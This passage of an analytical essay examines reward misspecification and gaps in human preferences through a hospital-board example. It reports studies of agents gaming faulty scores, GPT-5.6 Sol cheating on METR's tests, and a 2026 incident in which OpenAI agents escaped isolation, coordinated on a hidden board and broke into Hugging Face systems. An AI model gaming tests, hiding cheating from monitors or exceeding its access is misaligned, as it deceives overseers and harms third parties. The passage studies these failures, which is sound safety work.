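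Twenty-year plans may be harder to rank whoever writes them, so the test needs to compare the trained policy with the reference policy. Suppose reviewers can't rank 2% of the reference policy's one-year results and 3% of the trained policy's, and that these figures rise to 10% and 30% for twenty-year results. The difference due to training would grow from 1 percentage point to 20. With 200 independent comparisons for each policy at each length, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 8 points. A study of this size could detect such a large change, but it would probably miss outcomes that occur once in a thousand runs.

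Repeating the experiment with different training methods could show why length mattered. If the extra unranked outcomes disappeared under a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, accumulated divergence would be the likely cause. If they disappeared when clinicians approved each step in advance, the likely cause would be training on final results.

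## Judging whether more capable systems lose the protection

An assistant can submit a plan for a health system without hospitals only if it can come up with one and work out the details. A more capable assistant would find this easier, but it would also be better at understanding what the board meant by its request, and more likely to realize that the board wants to keep its hospital. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) makes the general point that more capable AI "cuts both ways".

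The chance that the assistant submits an unfamiliar plan is the chance that it comes up with one multiplied by the chance that it then chooses that plan. Suppose a stronger assistant comes up with such plans 10,000 times as often but chooses them 1% of the time instead of 50%, because it understands the board better. It would then submit them 200 times as often. If it came up with them only ten times as often, it would submit them a fifth as often.

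Better understanding helps most with clear violations. An assistant that understands the board knows its members would object to deleting patients from the waiting list. When values conflict, the assistant can recognize that the board has no settled view and offer it both the neonatal plan and the hip plan. But nobody has an opinion about life without hospitals, so the assistant can understand only that the board would want to be asked. In all of these cases, the assistant still has to act on what it understands, and its training may reward something else.

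### Stronger agents and sudden drops in quality

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how an agent's capability changes the effect of a faulty score. They trained agents on nine such scores in simulations of road traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They mainly varied the agents' number of parameters, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some of these environments they also tried longer training, finer control or better information.

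With five of the nine scores, stronger agents earned less of the true reward, which the researchers had defined separately. With four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain model size, usually because the agent switched to a different strategy.

In one simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to shorten the average journey time, but the score measured average speed. Smaller models merged the car, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger models stopped it before it could merge. Suppose all 20 cars drive at 25 metres per second if the car merges, and the other 19 drive at 28 if it stops. Stopping raises the average speed to 26.6, but the stopped car's passenger never arrives. Someone who had tested only the smaller models would have had little warning that larger ones would stop the car.

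A faulty score doesn't always become more harmful as agents improve. One of the Riverraid scores rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game's own points. Larger models flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both the score and the true reward rose.

None of these agents had learned from human text. Being more capable could make them better at raising the score but couldn't help them understand what drivers or patients wanted.

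### Can language models work out what people meant?

Language models can sometimes infer a task's purpose. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models small grid puzzles. The prompts showed the grid and the possible moves but not the goal. The researchers compared the reward visible to the agent with a hidden reward for doing what the puzzle's designers intended.

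In one puzzle, a boat is meant to complete laps of a track and earns visible reward from arrow tiles. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth over a single tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, an open model that reasons at length before acting, completed laps without being told to. It averaged a hidden reward of 48.4, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5-mini. A version of the Qwen model without the long reasoning scored −9.1, and only 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps.

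The reasoning model did less well in other puzzles. It took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present, and earned about twice as much visible reward as hidden reward. In a puzzle about letting people interrupt the agent, it got a high hidden score by accident, because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked onto it. An assessor who looked only at that score would have wrongly concluded that the model meant well.

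Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, which widened the difference between visible and hidden reward. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, so they settled on it before discovering a safer one. The puzzles are tiny, and the agents didn't know the goal, which partly explains why they missed it. Still, the results suggest that training on a faulty score can cancel the benefit of a model's initial competence. Stronger models had smaller shortfalls on SpecBench's programming tasks, so the effect of capability probably depends on both the task and the training.

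Sudden shifts may be partly predictable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and the step in each run at which at least half of the model's attempts used a loophole. Models that cheated more before training didn't always reach this point sooner, because the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem also mattered.

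The researchers then built a simulator and fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It predicted the typical step for a model with 4 billion parameters with an average error of 11%, while estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 24%. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that let training continue almost twice as long before cheating took over.

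This could let a developer use a small model to find out when a larger one is likely to start cheating. However, it requires a detector for that behaviour. A hospital could write a detector for deleted patient records, but it would be much harder to write one for every kind of plan that clinicians wouldn't know how to judge.

### Do capable models rank what people leave unranked?

A capable assistant could be safe in a gap if it hesitated there and asked for help. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report a trend in the opposite direction. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid hitting Earth. The models had to say which they preferred, answering only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, then fitted a statistical model in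 which each outcome's utility has a mean μ and a variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

More capable models chose more decisively, and a single ranking predicted their choices better. Cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed one. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete.

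This method can't show that a model has no gaps, because it makes the model rank every pair. A model could give decisive answers without cycles just by following a secondary rule, like the clinician who always favours younger patients when she can't rank two plans.

The paper includes an example that could have tested this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and always took the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by answering "A" in both orders, because counting such answers as an even split made the fitted rankings more accurate.

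But a gap would explain the example equally well. The thousand-dollar test for clinicians would work here with a smaller sum, since changing the sum by thousands of dollars can't distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and at $2,900, that would suggest a gap.

### What changes when a model may decline to choose

The answer format accounts for at least some of the decisiveness. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model about the same countries with and without a neutral answer. The model favoured some countries over others when it had no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when that option was available.

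That answer shows that an assessor could get either a strict ranking or perfect neutrality by changing the available answers. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o leaves the lives unranked, because the model may value them equally or may have been trained to give a neutral answer on such a sensitive subject.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing pairs of values such as truthfulness and privacy. The models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In detailed moral dilemmas, some models still mostly picked a side, while others almost never did. Allowing neutral answers about abstract values also meant that the remaining answers better predicted a model's forced choices in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Forcing a model to choose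 can therefore hide whether it has a strong preference or almost none.

Even forced choices may not fit one ranking. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) had models choose between 30 fixed alternatives and each of seven versions of an outcome, ranging from least to most desirable, for 100 outcomes. In the hospital, the versions might be hip replacement plans with increasingly good aftercare. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54%. Reasoning raised these figures to 59% and 74%, but the larger model still scored lower.

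The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Some failures may also come from gaps in a model's preferences. If a model ranks neither version of the hip plan against the neonatal plan, it could choose the basic hip plan over the neonatal plan in one forced choice and reject the improved hip plan in the next. Ajayi and colleagues interpret this pattern as incoherence, but forced choices can make incomplete preferences look like errors in models as well as in people.

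Two other studies find that one utility function isn't enough to describe a language model's preference judgments. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had language models estimate how much a person would pay for different items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one item for the other, but no single function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that a mixture of several rankings predicted the choices of seven open models better than one ranking did. Such a mixture resembles the family of utility functions that represents a partial ordering. However, some questions were about facts, such as city populations, so the different rankings may partly reflect uncertain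 knowledge.

These findings don't necessarily contradict *Utility Engineering*. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated its method with seven newer models and fitted one ranking for each model and subject. These rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices on average. A single ranking can be this accurate if most pairs are easy and the inconsistent answers fall mostly among the hard ones.

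Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. For example, they might tell a model that a sponsor would fund a policy it preferred if its essay won a competition. Judges preferred the essays and other texts written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly telling the models to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%. So the rankings may not be goals that the models pursue. But an assistant can fill a gap without having a goal of its own, just by answering when someone asks for a budget.

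### Why a full ranking shows no hesitation

In the formula from *Utility Engineering*, a model's confidence depends on the difference between two fitted utilities and on their variances, but not on the number of human judgments behind them. If two outcomes differ by 2 points in utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the higher one about 98% of the time, whether it is comparing night nurses with an unused software licence or today's hospitals with a health system without hospitals.

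A board that watched for wavering would therefore miss many gaps. Asking a second model may not help either, since Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities. They suspect overlapping training data causes this, so agreement between models would again be weak evidence of human judgment.

The board could tell its assistant to report when the available preferences don't settle a choice, but Hosseini and colleagues found that models struggle with this too. When someone's stated preferences didn't determine which of two bundles was better, two models almost never said so, although they answered every matched question that had an answer. The models tended instead to apply a lexicographic rule, which decides by the most important item on which the options differ. Describing the preferences in ordinary language didn't help.

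Suppose the board has only ranked neonatal care above hip replacements and hip replacements above eye surgery. It hasn't said whether more neonatal care is better than more of both kinds of surgery. If the assistant applies a lexicographic rule, it will choose neonatal care, and it might present that choice as if the board had already made it.

The other options available can also affect a system's choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that most models gave nearly complete preferences when they had to answer with a single token, but that the odds of choosing one option over another depended on what else was available. An assistant might therefore switch from the neonatal plan to the hip plan because someone added a third plan that nobody wanted. An assessor could check for this by adding and removing such plans.

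Mazeika and colleagues suggest rewriting a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly. This would let people choose how to fill the gaps, much as the hospital board could decide in advance how to weigh neonatal care against hip replacements. In their experiment, though, another language model played the citizens, six for each question. The simulated assembly could vote on any outcome, including ones no real citizen had thought about. An actual assembly would also need a way to say it had no view.

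### What happened in 2026

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026).

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this rule gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting the same attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours. R&D World reports an estimate of 71 hours when the cheating attempts are left out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports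 that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, and that METR doesn't think the model is far ahead of its rivals.

Cheating makes it harder to measure a system's ability. An assessor needs to know how well the assistant handles long tasks to judge whether it could design a health system without hospitals, but estimates of that ability for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of more than 20.

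The most serious incident happened in July. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around controls that isolated them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was the main cause, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

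Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, at OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research examined the events of July 7 to 13. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack and coordinated it on a hidden message board. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test they were taking. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Neither account suggests that they intended to cause damage.

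People can judge most of these outcomes without difficulty, as they can the traffic result from Pan and colleagues' simulations.

| Case | Can people readily rank the outcome? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A larger traffic model keeps a car from joining the motorway | Yes, since the passenger never arrives | Clear violation |
| A larger pandemic model imposes restrictions before many people are visibly ill | Not always, since people weigh health and political costs differently | Gap from conflict |
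| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on programming tasks | Yes, since METR's usual rule counts it as failure | Clear violation |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Yes, since nobody had authorized it | Clear violation |

In the pandemic task, the larger model kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low by acting early. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward included the political damage from restricting people who could see little sign of infection. Someone who cared less about that damage might prefer the larger model's policy. The drop in quality therefore depends partly on the weight given to political damage, which people dispute.

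The agents' motives don't affect how we classify the Hugging Face attack. People had no trouble judging the result, even if the agents didn't regard the attack as cheating. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards OpenAI uses for released products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

The two real incidents are clear violations, and neither shows a system reaching an outcome that people couldn't rank. But incident reports are a poor way to find such outcomes, because people report events that they recognize as wrong. If an assistant quietly chose hip replacements over neonatal care in a thousand hospitals, people would notice little to report. If people report 90% of clear violations and 1% of outcomes they couldn't rank, ten of each would produce about nine reports of violations and probably none of the unranked outcomes.

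### Do violations suggest that gaps will follow?

The July incident shows that the limits on those agents failed to keep their behaviour acceptable. One could argue that the same limits would fail to prevent unfamiliar outcomes. The agents pursued a score by means their developers hadn't planned for, and an assistant might arrive at an unfamiliar health system by similarly unplanned means. People were also slow to respond. OpenAI traced the behaviour to more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

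However, human text describes breaking into computers at length, and the tests were about cybersecurity, so the agents didn't have to move far from what they had read or what their task involved. Producing a workable design for a health system without hospitals would take them much further. Because safeguards were reduced, the incident is also weak evidence of how well the usual ones work.

The number of agents matters too. Suppose the reference policy would take some forbidden action once in a thousand attempts. If 1,200 agents each made one attempt, we would expect about one to take it even if training had changed nothing. Other agents could then read about it on the message board and copy it. If the rate were one in a billion, the chance that any of the 1,200 agents would take the action for others to copy would be only about one in a million.

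The incident is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that limits would fail against unfamiliar plans. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that they would fail at 50%. If such an incident is 90% likely when limits would fail and 60% likely when they would hold, it should raise the assessor's estimate of failure to 60%.

The agents' transcripts could provide much better evidence. OpenAI could calculate how likely the decisive actions were under the model before reinforcement learning, given the same instructions and history. If the probability was one in a thousand, many attempts or about 7 nats of training would have been enough to produce those actions. If it was one in a billion, the system had already moved far enough from the original model to make some very rare plans likely. As with budgets, the comparison should cover types of action as well as exact words.

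### Can AI-assisted review keep up?

If AI systems can produce work faster than people can check it, other AI systems might help check it. This could work well for clear violations. An AI reviewer could read every line of a 110,000-line program and point out faults that a programmer would recognize as faults. Judging by OpenAI's claim about its product safeguards, automatic review might have caught the July attack if it had been running.

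Finding problems isn't enough, though. Deng and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that loopholes in training tasks had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. They also warn that if a developer includes a detector in the reward, the model may learn to hide its cheating. OpenAI's plans after the incident include more monitoring of its models' reasoning, but that monitoring would become less useful if training made the reasoning harder to read.

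When values conflict, an AI reviewer could show the board what each budget sacrifices and which past decisions resemble it. It shouldn't make the choice, because it may resolve the conflict in the same way as the assistant it is reviewing. The hospital should at least let the reviewer answer that the board's preferences don't settle the matter, and test it on cases where this is the correct answer. The studies of forced choices suggest that a reviewer limited to "approve" or "reject" will sound much surer than it should.

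Unfamiliar plans are harder to judge because people need experience as well as information. An AI reviewer could simulate a health system without hospitals, describe a typical day for a patient and suggest a small trial. This would save reading time, but people would still have to go through the trial before they could judge the plan. Suppose clinicians need ten days to study a plan and a year to try it. A reviewer that makes the studying ten times faster would cut the total from 375 days to 366. If the assistant's stronger successor proposes ten times as many unfamiliar plans a year, the hospital will fall behind unless it can run many trials at once or limits how many plans it accepts.

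An AI reviewer could also give people opinions instead of helping them form their own. Clinicians who know nothing about life without hospitals may adopt the view of whichever system explains it to them. Researchers could test for this by giving two groups the same unfamiliar plan and the same amount of time, with an assistant that argues for the plan in one group and against it in the other. A third group would have no assistant, and everyone could answer that they couldn't compare the plan with today's hospitals. If both assisted groups reached the same ranking while the third still couldn't compare, the assistants probably extended human judgment. If each assisted group sided with its own assistant, human values would still not rank the plan, even though fewer people would say they couldn't judge it.
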